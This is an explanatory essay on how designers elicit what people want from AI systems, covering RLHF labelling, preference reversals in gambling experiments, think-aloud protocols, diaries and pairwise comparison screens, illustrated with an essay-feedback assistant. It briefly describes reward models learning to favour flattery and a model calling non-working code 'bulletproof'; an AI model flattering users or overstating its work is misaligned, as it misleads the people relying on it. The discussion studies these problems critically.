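# Eliciting what people want from an AI system: methods from human-computer interaction and their limits

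## What an elicitation method has to find out

Elicitation is any procedure for getting information about what a person wants. Builders of AI systems depend on it because a system that writes, advises or acts for someone can work exactly as designed and still not do what that person wants. Many of the procedures come from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. Researchers watch people work, interview them, ask them which of two outputs is better, let them adjust a system as they go, or record what they do with it. Each procedure yields answers, in words, clicks or behaviour, but the hard part is knowing what an answer is evidence of. Psychologists and economists were arguing about this long before anyone trained a language model.

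### An assistant that comments on drafts

Suppose an essayist is setting up a language-model assistant to comment on her drafts. The set-up screen offers encouraging or blunt comments. She has just finished a draft she is pleased with, and she picks "encouraging". A month later, an editor rejects the essay because of a hole in the argument that the assistant hadn't pointed out, and she insists that she wanted blunt comments all along. She may be right, or she may have started wanting them only when the essay was rejected.

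Her answer can become a line in the standing instructions that the model receives with every draft, such as "be encouraging, and mention weaknesses gently." She can read and change that line. A developer can instead turn her answer into a scoring rule. The assistant writes five comments, a second model scores each one for warmth and for naming a specific weakness, and she sees only the comment with the highest score. That rule sets a trade-off between warmth and criticism that she never stated. Her answer can also become a training label. She sees two comments on the same paragraph and clicks the warmer one, and the developer stores the paragraph, the chosen comment and the rejected one, but not her reason for choosing.

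Labels of this kind feed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe in three stages. First, annotators compare pairs of responses for the developer. The developer then trains a reward model on those judgments to predict which outputs people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is needed because the annotators could not judge every output themselves. The procedure relies on the assumptions that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. If annotators chose flattering responses because they were pleasant to read, the reward model will tend to score flattery highly, and the assistant will flatter writers who had no part in the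 labelling.

### Values, goals, preferences and responses

A value is a broad and lasting standard that a person uses to judge many options, such as honesty. A goal is something she is trying to bring about in a particular task. A preference is her ranking of one option over another in a given situation. A response is a single recorded act, such as a click, a rating or a sentence in an interview. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) arranges values, goals and preferences as a hierarchy, drawing on *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a thematic analysis of 172 papers. In the running example, the writer values both honesty and keeping up the nerve to write at all. Her goal is to send the essay off by Friday. She prefers the gentler of two comments on a paragraph of her essay, and her response is a click at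 eleven on a Tuesday night.

An elicitation method collects only responses, and what people want has to be inferred from them. Hegemann and colleagues illustrate how this inference can fail with the example of a digital assistant that answers its user's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses because the user has refused such requests before for the sake of consistency. The user would have granted this one, but the assistant had only a record of past decisions, without the values behind them.

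*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, draws finer distinctions. An AI system might do what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour shows she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is in her interest, or what accords with values. The writer's clicks show that she prefers warm comments, but she might want frank ones if she knew what was wrong with the draft. According to the review, researchers often use the terms for these goals interchangeably.

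Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how common the habit is in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four heavily cited papers, then selected the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two team members reviewed each paper using a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90% of the papers treated values as measurable. Preferences served as a proxy for values in 82%, while 9% treated principles as the basis instead.

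Both headline figures need some care. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to lean on preferences, and the 82% describes one school of work better than it describes all thinking about values in AI. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, with a kappa of 0.22, and 86% of the time on preferences versus principles, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete). Kappa drops when most answers are the same, as they were here, and a version that corrects for this gives 0.50 and 0.71. The 82% is therefore the more reliable figure. Even so, a gap this large is hard to attribute to the readers' disagreement.

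*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the use of preferences to stand in for values the "preferentist" approach, and objects that preferences miss much of the meaning of what people value. When a writer ranks one comment on her draft above another, the ranking does not record whether she found the lower one dishonest or merely clumsy, and an assistant would need to know which before commenting on her next draft. But "honesty" on its own gives an assistant very little guidance about a particular paragraph, whereas a ranking of two actual comments is specific, and anyone can check it by asking again. Designers can reasonably collect preferences as evidence about values, as long as they remember that they are inferring the values.

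### Reporting a preference or forming one

That inference depends on another, from the response to the preference. Suppose the writer already ranked gentle comments above blunt ones before anyone asked. She then reports that ranking when she clicks, with some error, since she may misread a comment or be tired. On this reporting account, elicitation is like weighing an object. The designer averages several readings, and the errors cancel out if they are independent and unbiased. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are critical of RLHF, accept that this works when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many judgments plausibly meet these conditions. For example, if one comment misquotes her paragraph and another catches a real contradiction in it, the writer will pick the second on any day and however the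 designer asks the question.

According to the construction account, she cannot have a ready-made ranking of every possible comment on every possible draft, so when asked, she makes one from what the question and the setting bring to mind: her pleasure at having finished, the sound of the word "blunt", the last person who was unkind about her work. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people generally do this when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. They build their preferences on the spot rather than looking them up on a "master list", for example by relying on the most prominent feature or ignoring whatever the options have in common.

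Both accounts can explain a single click, but they predict different results when someone asks the same thing in two ways. Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006, first published in 1990) applies it to choices and prices, so someone who prefers A to B should also set a higher minimum selling price on A. Physical measurement meets this requirement. For example, two stones rank the same by weight whether one compares them on a balance or weighs each separately on a scale. If people report rankings they already hold, their choices and prices should agree too, apart from slips.

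### Two bets in Las Vegas

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, built pairs of bets to make choosing and pricing disagree. In Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the participants were students. For the follow-up, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, installed a computer, a roulette wheel and a professional dealer on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino, where 44 people completed 53 games with their own money. One of the pairs was this:

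| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Chance of losing | Amount lost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips | 9 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips | 9 chips |

The P bet offers a high probability of a modest win, and the $ bet offers a low probability of a large one. Neither choice is a mistake, because the bets have the same expected value, the average result over many plays: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24)/12 = 9 for the P bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9 for the $ bet.

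Players first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet alone, were told they owned it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then used the roulette wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered; otherwise the player had to play it. This procedure gives players a reason to name their true price, because a player who asks too much may have to play a bet after turning down an offer that was worth more to him, and one who asks too little may sell a bet for less than it is worth to him.

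Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often but put the higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% asked more for the $ bet. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic counted 229 choices of the P bet, and in 185 of them (81%) the same player later priced the $ bet higher. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, occurred in 25 of 255 cases. The stakes were small. Players could set a chip's value anywhere from 5 cents to $5, and in 32 of the 53 games they chose 5 cents.

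Someone who sticks to such a pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose he prefers the P bet to the $ bet but values the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14 (invented prices). He will buy the $ bet for 14, swap it for the P bet, which he likes better, and sell that for 8. He has lost 6 chips, and the same trades can be repeated. Slovic reports that experimenters did this to some participants.

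Lichtenstein and Slovic compared the students' answers with a null model in which people hold firm preferences and simply make mistakes. In the model, q is the share of cases in which the person really prefers the P bet, r is the chance of choosing against that preference, s is the chance of pricing against it, and the two kinds of error are independent. The share of predicted reversals minus the share of opposite ones is then (1 − 2q)(r − s), which is zero if people err equally often in both tasks. In the casino the difference was (185 − 25)/484, or 33 percentage points, so mistakes alone could produce the result only if one of the two tasks went wrong in at least a third of cases. The students of 1971 also did not answer like people who were guessing. After each choice they rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 65% of them never used the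 "slight" rating. Students who had chosen the P bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they stayed consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the explanation that people who have to name a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. A choice has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. The casino experiment was a good test of this anchoring explanation because half of the bets were mirror images in which the large sum was a loss. For those bets the effect reversed, as the explanation predicts. Of the 112 times that players chose the unfavourable $ bet, they put the better price on the P bet 85 times. If players overpriced $ bets only because they enjoyed the action, the effect should have faded rather than reversed.

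According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Reversals also occur without gambling. In a 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 74% of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet participants put the higher price on the later payment 75% of the time.

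Reversals did finally vanish in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result fits two explanations. On the reporting account, people already had a real preference and revealed it once they had reason to concentrate. But they could also have avoided the penalties by settling on a ranking they did not have when they arrived. Either way, a designer cannot rely on this effect, because no set-up screen penalizes the writer round after round for contradicting herself.

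### What a constructed answer is worth

Slovic's argument implies that if choosing and pricing produce different rankings of the bets, and neither procedure has authority over the other, people may have had no ranking before they were asked. Calling the $ bet "overpriced" therefore does not mean that the choice showed the true preference and the price distorted it. For hard decisions, Slovic concludes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". He also quotes the view, which he had put forward with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, that people who design surveys of environmental values should work as architects, not as archaeologists. On this view, the designer of a set-up screen would help create the preference that the screen records.

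Constructed preferences are still useful data. They show which considerations a person weighed when she answered, and the experiments with bets show how regular that weighing can be. In the second of the 1971 studies, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave students 49 pairs of bets. The more the $ bet could lose relative to the P bet, the more students chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the losses had no such effect on their bids. The ratio of the two possible winnings affected bids (0.55) but had almost no relation to choices (−0.03). The choices therefore reveal a good deal about how these students treat losses, but they would be a poor guide to the students' bids. The writer's click on the gentler comment is likewise evidence of something about how she reads comments side by side on a Tuesday night. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of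 contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. They exclude cases where the variation follows the wording of the question or the position of the options, and cases where there was no preference in the first place.

### Answers with no view behind them

Public opinion researchers call the last possibility a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone who has no view on the question. Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of his evidence, when interviewers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, earlier and later answers correlated quite weakly on several issues, and many respondents seemed to answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Ghafouri and colleagues also review later survey research, which found that the distribution of answers shifts greatly when a survey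 offers "I don't know" as an option, and that non-attitudes do not predict what people do.

People who have views can still give answers that correlate weakly over time, because they change their minds between interviews or because the questions are vague. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller offered another explanation, that people hold a mixture of considerations on a topic and answer from whichever are uppermost in their minds, so their answers vary. That is much closer to constructing a preference when asked than to having no view, and a designer would respond to it differently. If the writer wavers between warm and blunt comments because she cares about both her morale and her argument, the designer should ask about each. If she has never thought about whether comments should go paragraph by paragraph or theme by theme, the designer should let her skip the question and should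 give no weight to any answer she gives.

### Four checks for stability

A preference is stable, in the sense used here, if it stays the same when someone repeats the question, rewords it, reorders it or asks it in another format. Stability does not show that the person and the designer mean the same thing by their words. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent. Stability also does not settle whether praise a person enjoys today should outweigh criticism they want on reflection. But an unstable answer is a poor basis for a prompt, a scoring rule or a label, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some of the annotations they examined in two RLHF datasets were unstable.

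1. Repetition. She sees the same two comments on the same paragraph again, after long enough to have forgotten her first choice. If her second answer matches the first no more often than a coin toss would, over a number of such pairs, she may have no view on what separates the comments. A long gap also leaves time for an honest change of mind, so the interval needs some thought.

2. Rewording. The set-up screen offers "frank" comments in place of "blunt" ones, with the same sample comment beneath. A different answer to the same sample means that she was responding to the word.

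3. Reordering. The gentle comment moves from the left of the screen to the right, or the question about tone comes after the question about her deadline. Neither change gives her a reason to want something else.

4. Change of format. She rates each comment by itself on a ten-point scale, after having chosen between them. This is procedure invariance applied to drafts, and the casino results are the reason to include it: players could have made the same choice every time, and set the same price every time, and the two would still have disagreed.

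## Watching and listening to people at work

Each of those four checks repeats a question that somebody has to choose first. The set-up screen offers "encouraging" and "blunt" because a designer assumed that writers differ mainly in how much criticism they can take. They may differ more in when they want comments, or in whether they want a machine to read a first draft at all. In that case the writer's answer could be the same each time and still miss what matters to her. Designers can find out what to ask by watching and listening to people as they use the system.

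The usual method is thinking aloud, in which people say what is going through their minds as they work. Psychologists used it to study problem solving, and according to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), the data informed some of the first computer models of human thought. Since the early 1980s, evaluators have also used it to find where people get stuck in software. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) cites several surveys in which practitioners rank thinking aloud among their most important tools.

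### Running a session

The task should be something the writer would do anyway, such as revising two pages of her own essay with the assistant's comments in the margin. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, say that undisturbed attention to the task is perhaps the most important condition for hearing someone's thoughts without altering them. The researcher therefore asks her to revise the pages, not to judge the comments, and learns how she responds to the comments from what she says and does as she works. Some comments should be gentle and some blunt, in an order that varies from writer to writer, so that reactions to tone aren't confused with effects of order.

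Most people are used to explaining themselves to whoever is listening, so they need practice in not doing so. Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. They hope to hear fragments like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", which would mean little to anyone who didn't know the sum. Hertzum and Holmegaard also had people count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals, and take apart and reassemble a pen. Counting windows is good practice for the writer because she has to turn a picture into words, as she will when a paragraph seems lopsided to her.

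The instruction can be short: "Please revise these pages as you normally would, and say whatever passes through your mind. You don't need to explain anything to me." It should not mention tone, praise or criticism, or she will start looking out for them.

If the participant goes quiet for more than a few seconds, the researcher says only "keep talking". Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used "Please tell me what you are thinking" and needed it only about once in 50 trials. They advise researchers to train participants beforehand and prompt them as little as possible. A question like "Why did you ignore that one?" has to wait until the participant has finished the task.

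Many researchers are less strict. In *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a study of how people with screen readers use moderation tools on Facebook and X, interviewers broke long silences with questions such as "What are you trying to do on this screen?" They did this because people concentrating on very fast synthetic speech can forget to talk. But asking about goals may lead people to state a goal they had not been thinking about.

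The researcher makes synchronized recordings of the writer's voice and screen, and saves the text of every comment because a language model may comment differently on the same paragraph next time. Without these records, the researcher could not tell what the writer was reacting to when she said "oh, come on". Afterwards, the researcher transcribes the recording, splits it into short utterances and sorts them with a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and examples. Here the categories might be reading a comment, judging whether it is right, reacting to its tone, planning a change, and everything else. A second person should code the same transcript independently, and neither coder should know which tone setting the writer went on to choose.

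Silences are hard to code. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* points out that a long silence can mean the person is under heavy mental load or is doing something so practised that it no longer takes conscious thought. Silence after a blunt comment is therefore not evidence that the person didn't mind it. Coding also took so much training and time that, according to *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, studies traditionally had only one or a few participants. Automatic coding now makes larger samples practical.

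### Three levels of verbal report

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the reason for holding back "why" questions. In its model, people can report what they are attending to while they attend to it. Reports differ in how much mental processing has to happen between the thought and the words.

| Level | What the writer puts into words | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something already in her mind as words | "Despite this, the council… no. Even so, the council…" |
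| 2 | Something she is attending to in another form, such as an image or a sense of shape | "It's sort of baggy in the middle here." |
| 3 | Something she has to select, look for or work out in order to say it | "I skipped that comment because it sounded like my old supervisor." |

Ericsson and Simon expect reports at Levels 1 and 2 not to change the course of thought, although finding words for an image may slow it down. Level 3 covers more than explanations. In their example, drivers who have to report every traffic hazard they notice must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. The writer would likewise start checking each comment for harshness if the researcher told her to speak up whenever one seemed harsh.

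Asking for reasons is a particular problem because people often don't know them. The writer may have skipped the comment without thinking of her supervisor, and come up with that explanation only when someone asked for one. Ericsson and Simon cite research by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. Having to explain can also change what people do next. In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon argue that people who have to make their thinking clear to a listener drift towards more orderly strategies, which are easier to describe. A person choosing between options may similarly drift towards the one that is easiest to defend.

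The model is awkward for studying preferences because, as Hertzum and Holmegaard note, Ericsson and Simon explicitly leave feelings out of the thoughts they set out to study. How much a blunt comment hurts the writer, or a kind one encourages her, is much of what the designer of this assistant wants to know. In a strict session, the designer will learn this only if the writer happens to mention it unprompted. Asking her how each comment made her feel will get an answer every time, but it will be a Level 3 answer to a question she might never have asked herself.

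### Whether talking changes what people do

Reactivity occurs when the method of studying people changes what they do or choose. The best evidence that strict thinking aloud avoids it is a 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best, which pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and compared people who gave verbal reports with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People asked to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of verbal report tended to make tasks take longer. The near-zero figure rests on only some of the 94 studies. Hertzum and Holmegaard count 47 studies of strict thinking aloud, with 1,995 participants, and 27 of explanation, with 875. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how measuring people's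 thinking affects it, accepts the overall result but warns that the effect may depend on the task.

Russo and colleagues had already found two tasks where thinking aloud changed people's accuracy. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem, to be solved either aloud or in silence. Talking raised accuracy at choosing between two gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy at adding three-digit numbers mentally by 14. The gambling task tested calculation rather than preference, because students were told to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff. One pair offered a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. These are worth $2.21 and $2.32 on average, so the second was correct, and a student who chose the first because they preferred the bigger prize would have been marked wrong. Unlike the gamblers in Las Vegas, who could choose whichever bet they liked, Russo's students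 had to multiply, and talking seems to have made them do it more carefully.

One explanation Russo and colleagues offer is that students put in more effort because they expected the experimenter to hear their mistakes. They call this speculative, and each of these accuracy figures comes from only six students. If the explanation is right, it matters for the assistant, because a writer with a researcher beside her may want to be heard taking criticism well.

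Russo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between talking and silence across their four tasks combined, even though talking helped with one task and hurt another. An average close to zero over 47 studies could hide opposite effects in the same way. Because the effect can differ between tasks, Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent group in each new study instead of relying on theory to predict that talking won't affect accuracy.

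Few people in usability work follow the strict procedure. *Usability Testing* describes professionals asking users for their feelings, expectations and redesign ideas. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared this relaxed style with strict thinking aloud and with silence while people did tasks on websites. Strict thinking aloud made tasks take longer but had little or no other effect. People in the relaxed version also took longer, and they spent more of the time looking around, moved about more within and between pages, and experienced a higher mental workload. Similarly, a writer who has to give opinions on the assistant's comments might open ones she would normally skip, and the designer would conclude that writers read every comment.

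Even the strict version of thinking aloud can affect how people perform when something keeps interrupting them. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people play a code-breaking game, half of them thinking aloud, while a second task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. Those thinking aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions, and the effect of talking on how many codes people broke depended on whether a sound, a visual signal or both announced the interruption. A time limit on the code-breaking did not change the effects of talking. An assistant that posts comments while the writer is typing also interrupts her, so a think-aloud session could mislead researchers about how disruptive those comments are.

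### Why a puzzle score says little about a preference

Most of this evidence concerns performance on tasks with right answers, where a change in thinking may not show in the results. One of the anagrams in Russo's experiment was GORRI. A student who talks may try the letters in a different order from one who doesn't, but if both find "rigor", they get the same score. The writer choosing between a gentle comment and a blunt one has no right answer to find. If talking makes her dwell on whether the comments are correct, when in silence she would have noticed mainly how they sounded, she may choose differently. On the construction account, a method that affects what she has in mind could also affect her ranking, even if it has no effect on her ability to solve anagrams.

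*Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026) comes somewhat closer to what a designer needs, because it examines how people reached their conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves. Participants drew conclusions from measurements in a physics task while a camera tracked their eyes. Those who thought aloud did not differ significantly from the others in where they looked (p = 0.713) or in how they justified their conclusions in writing (p = 0.805). This is evidence against thinking aloud having a large effect on attention, at least in that task. But some categories contained so few observations that the researchers had to simulate the p-values, and a comparison with such sparse data can easily miss a moderate effect.

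Some people who have talked through their work with an AI system report that talking affected them. In *PointAloud* (2026), a study of a design tool that responds to speech and pointing, one user said that speaking "helps me to reflect on my own thinking". Another was a little afraid at first that the system would judge them. These are individual impressions, and we can't tell from them what either person would have chosen in silence. But reflecting more, or wanting not to be judged, could plausibly move a writer from "encouraging" to "blunt".

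A designer who wants to know whether thinking aloud or answering questions changes what people choose has to compare their choices directly. She could assign writers at random to work in silence, to think aloud strictly, or to answer questions as they go, and then have everyone choose a tone setting without speaking. If half of the silent group chose "blunt", she would need about 390 writers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in another group, at the usual 5% significance level. She would still need more than 90 in each group to detect a rise to 70%. A typical think-aloud study has only a handful of participants, so she would be unlikely to detect either difference with one.

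### Visits, interviews and diaries

Thinking aloud is also limited to the task that the researcher sets. In contextual inquiry, the researcher goes to where the person normally works, watches her do her own work and asks about it as it happens, much as an apprentice would. He also tells her how he interprets what he sees, so that she can correct him. He might discover that the essayist reads the comments aloud to a co-author, which makes blunt ones embarrassing. Or she might paste them into a separate file and open it two days later, when she can face it. He would not have discovered either habit by giving her two prepared pages in an office. The second habit suggests that she needs a way to delay comments more than a choice of tone.

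The researcher's questions during such a visit call for Level 3 reports, so the visit isn't a record of undisturbed behaviour. It is useful for showing which situations exist. After learning about the co-author, for example, the designer can ask other writers whether anyone else sees their comments.

Interviews are cheaper than visits, and a language model can now conduct them, though that creates other problems. They can cover events that nobody was there to watch, but they depend on memory. Russo and colleagues also tested how much people could recall immediately after solving a problem. Students who had only their answer in front of them made 25% fewer statements about the addition problems than students who talked while working, and 74% fewer about a set of picture puzzles. Students who were shown the original problem generally said more, but Russo and colleagues suspect that they were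 partly solving it again instead of remembering. Similarly, showing the writer a comment she ignored last month will jog her memory, but it will also help her make up a plausible reason for ignoring it.

Asking about one occasion still helps. Ericsson and Simon point out that people answer a general question by piecing together whatever episodes they happen to recall. If asked "How do you like to receive feedback?", the writer may theorize about herself, but she can answer "What did you do with the last comment you disagreed with?" by recalling a specific event.

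A diary shortens the gap between the event and the report. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep a "misalignment diary" for the two weeks before a workshop. Misalignment meant any moment when the response didn't fit what made sense, felt right or seemed important in the situation. In each entry, participants recorded what they were trying to do and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it, and how it turned out. The essayist's entry might read: "I wanted a check on the ending before sending the essay. It praised the story about my father's illness as 'vivid'. I closed the window and sent the essay without checking the ending."

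The entries included things a designer with a list of tone settings probably wouldn't think of. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another got code fixes that the model called "bulletproof" but that didn't work. A third wanted advice on protecting distressed research participants, and the model objected to excluding people in a mental health crisis. Some participants had no complaints.

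In the three-hour workshops that followed, participants discussed their entries in small groups, starting with what had happened, then why it mattered, and then which value was at stake. Arzberger and colleagues gave them no list of values to choose from, to avoid influencing their answers. Participants named research integrity and reliability, but also sustainability and care for people. One participant proposed a daily limit on use, and several groups treated not using the model as a legitimate response to misalignment. A set-up screen that offers a choice of two tones cannot record that a writer doesn't want the model to work on a particular draft.

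The diary entries are reasonable evidence that these misfits happened, but not of how often, since participants were looking for misfits and did not log every satisfactory exchange. Looking for them may also have made people notice more of them. The values identified in the workshops are less certain. Arzberger and colleagues found that values rarely came up explicitly and participants often struggled to connect an incident with one. A researcher who names "intellectual humility" after an hour's discussion with colleagues may have found words for something she already cared about, or may have formed the value during the discussion. A designer could find out which by asking her again later, on her own, about a new incident.

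### One word with several meanings

A value that people readily name can also mislead a designer, because they may mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open question from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents imagined instructing an AI model and wrote a few sentences on how it should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers. The next most common, friendliness and support, appeared in 23%.

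People who went into detail meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the model to present all sides so they could form their own opinions. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and many wanted the model to admit when it wasn't sure. Some of these meanings are compatible, since a model can cite its sources and admit uncertainty in the same answer. But someone who trusts expert consensus and someone who suspects experts of hiding unpopular truths will disagree about which answer to a contested question is truthful.

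The number of people who hold each view is unknown. Most of those who requested truthfulness wrote only "factual", "accurate" or something similar, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not count how many of the rest meant each thing. Their evidence shows that the word is ambiguous, which makes it risky to build into a scoring rule, but it doesn't show that the public divides into camps. A follow-up question would have helped. If the essayist says she wants "honest" comments, she may mean that the assistant should tell her when the argument fails, or only that it shouldn't praise sentences it would score badly. An interviewer can show her a comment of each kind and ask which she meant.

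Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 conversations between participants and language models. They found 12 responses that contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Those users may well have wanted the truth but not known which answer was accurate. A designer couldn't learn that from their choices or from a written request for "facts"; someone would have to ask them what they had checked.

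### What small samples and coding limit

Arzberger and colleagues had 12 participants, a normal number for this kind of work. If one writer in ten runs into a given problem, and the participants are a random sample of writers, the chance that at least one of the 12 has it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. For a problem that affects one writer in a hundred, the chance is about 11%. Small studies are therefore quite good at finding common problems but poor at ruling anything out. If none of the 12 mentions a problem, it could still affect up to about 22% of writers (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The study is less informative than these calculations suggest, because Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks and all the participants were using models for research. Other writers, such as essayists, may have different problems.

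A larger sample reduces this uncertainty, but the results still depend on the judgment of whoever codes the answers. With 1,500 respondents, the 49% for truthfulness would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points if they were a random sample. But when a second person coded a tenth of the answers, the two coders agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.49 across the categories. Some of the categories overlap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe requests for the AI to be "helpful" under both friendship and love (23%) and utility (22%), and they name friendship and love as a category that the coders interpreted differently. Honesty is a separate category, at 9%, and merging it with truthfulness would have either raised the 49% or left it unchanged.

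The wording of the question also affected the answers. It mentioned professional assistance and storytelling as contexts in which people might want different behaviour, and many of the 12% who asked for customisation brought up that contrast. Respondents took a median of 13 minutes to complete the whole survey of about 20 questions, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

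Arzberger and colleagues did not calculate agreement between coders. Two of them grouped the material separately and then discussed their differences, because they thought several readings of such material can be legitimate. That is defensible for a study meant to generate ideas, but a designer who wants to count how many writers feel patronised needs a codebook that a stranger could apply with much the same result. Showing the writer how her remarks were coded is also worthwhile. If one is labelled "defensive about structure", she may explain that she had already tried the suggested order and dropped it. She may also object because the label is accurate and she doesn't like it, so the researcher should keep both the label and her objection.

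## Asking people to choose between two outputs

A choice between two comments needs no codebook, because the writer clicks one and any two people would record her answer in the same way. She can also choose without being able to say what she wants from a comment, which is a large part of why developers use comparisons to collect labels for RLHF. But her click shows only which of the two comments she chose on a screen that somebody else designed.

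### Building the screen

To find out how much bluntness the writer will accept, the designer should write the same criticism twice at about the same length, for example "An example might make your third paragraph more convincing" and "Your third paragraph is unconvincing without an example." A choice between these is mostly about tone. If the designer instead pairs any two comments the assistant happens to produce, the blunter one may also be the one that found a flaw in the argument. Some pairs should still be unedited outputs, because in real use comments will differ in tone, length and accuracy all at once.

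The writer shouldn't see a label that reveals either comment's source, such as "encouraging mode." The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) label responses only A and B and assign the letters at random for each pair, so annotators can't learn to expect the newer system's response under B.

The question shown with the two outputs should say what the choice is for. If the outputs are comments on an essay, someone asked "Which comment do you prefer?" may pick the one they enjoyed reading, while "Which comment would you rather have before the essay goes to an editor?" asks them to consider how they would use it. Both wordings influence the choice, so the designer has to pick the one that matches the decision the data will inform and then keep it, because answers to different questions should not be counted together.

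If the screen has only two buttons, a person who has no preference has to invent one. *REPA* (2025), which compares chatbots in Russian, lets annotators answer that both are good or both are bad. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a screen with a "tie" button and another for "both bad / cannot judge". The second button covers two problems that need different fixes. If both comments are useless to the writer, the assistant has to produce better ones. If she can't judge them because she has forgotten what the paragraph was for, the screen should show her the page. A separate button for each problem would be easy to add.

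People reject every option often enough that forcing them to choose hides useful information. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators read four replies to each of about 400 situations and marked every reply they found acceptable. Both rejected all four replies in 20 situations, and at least one did in 46. Asking them only for the best reply would have recorded a winner in every situation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, lets annotators reject both responses only for egregious faults. That rule suits a developer who needs as many labels as possible, but a designer setting up an assistant for one writer will learn more from the writer's rejections.

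In HelpSteer3, people also say whether the winner is slightly better, better or much better. Plain choices don't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. A writer who always slightly prefers the gentle comment will choose it 20 times out of 20, and so will a writer who can't bear the blunt one. The grades are only roughly comparable between people, since some people avoid the ends of any scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions that a developer can use such grades in training by requiring a wider gap in scores when the answer was "much better", or by giving that comparison more weight.

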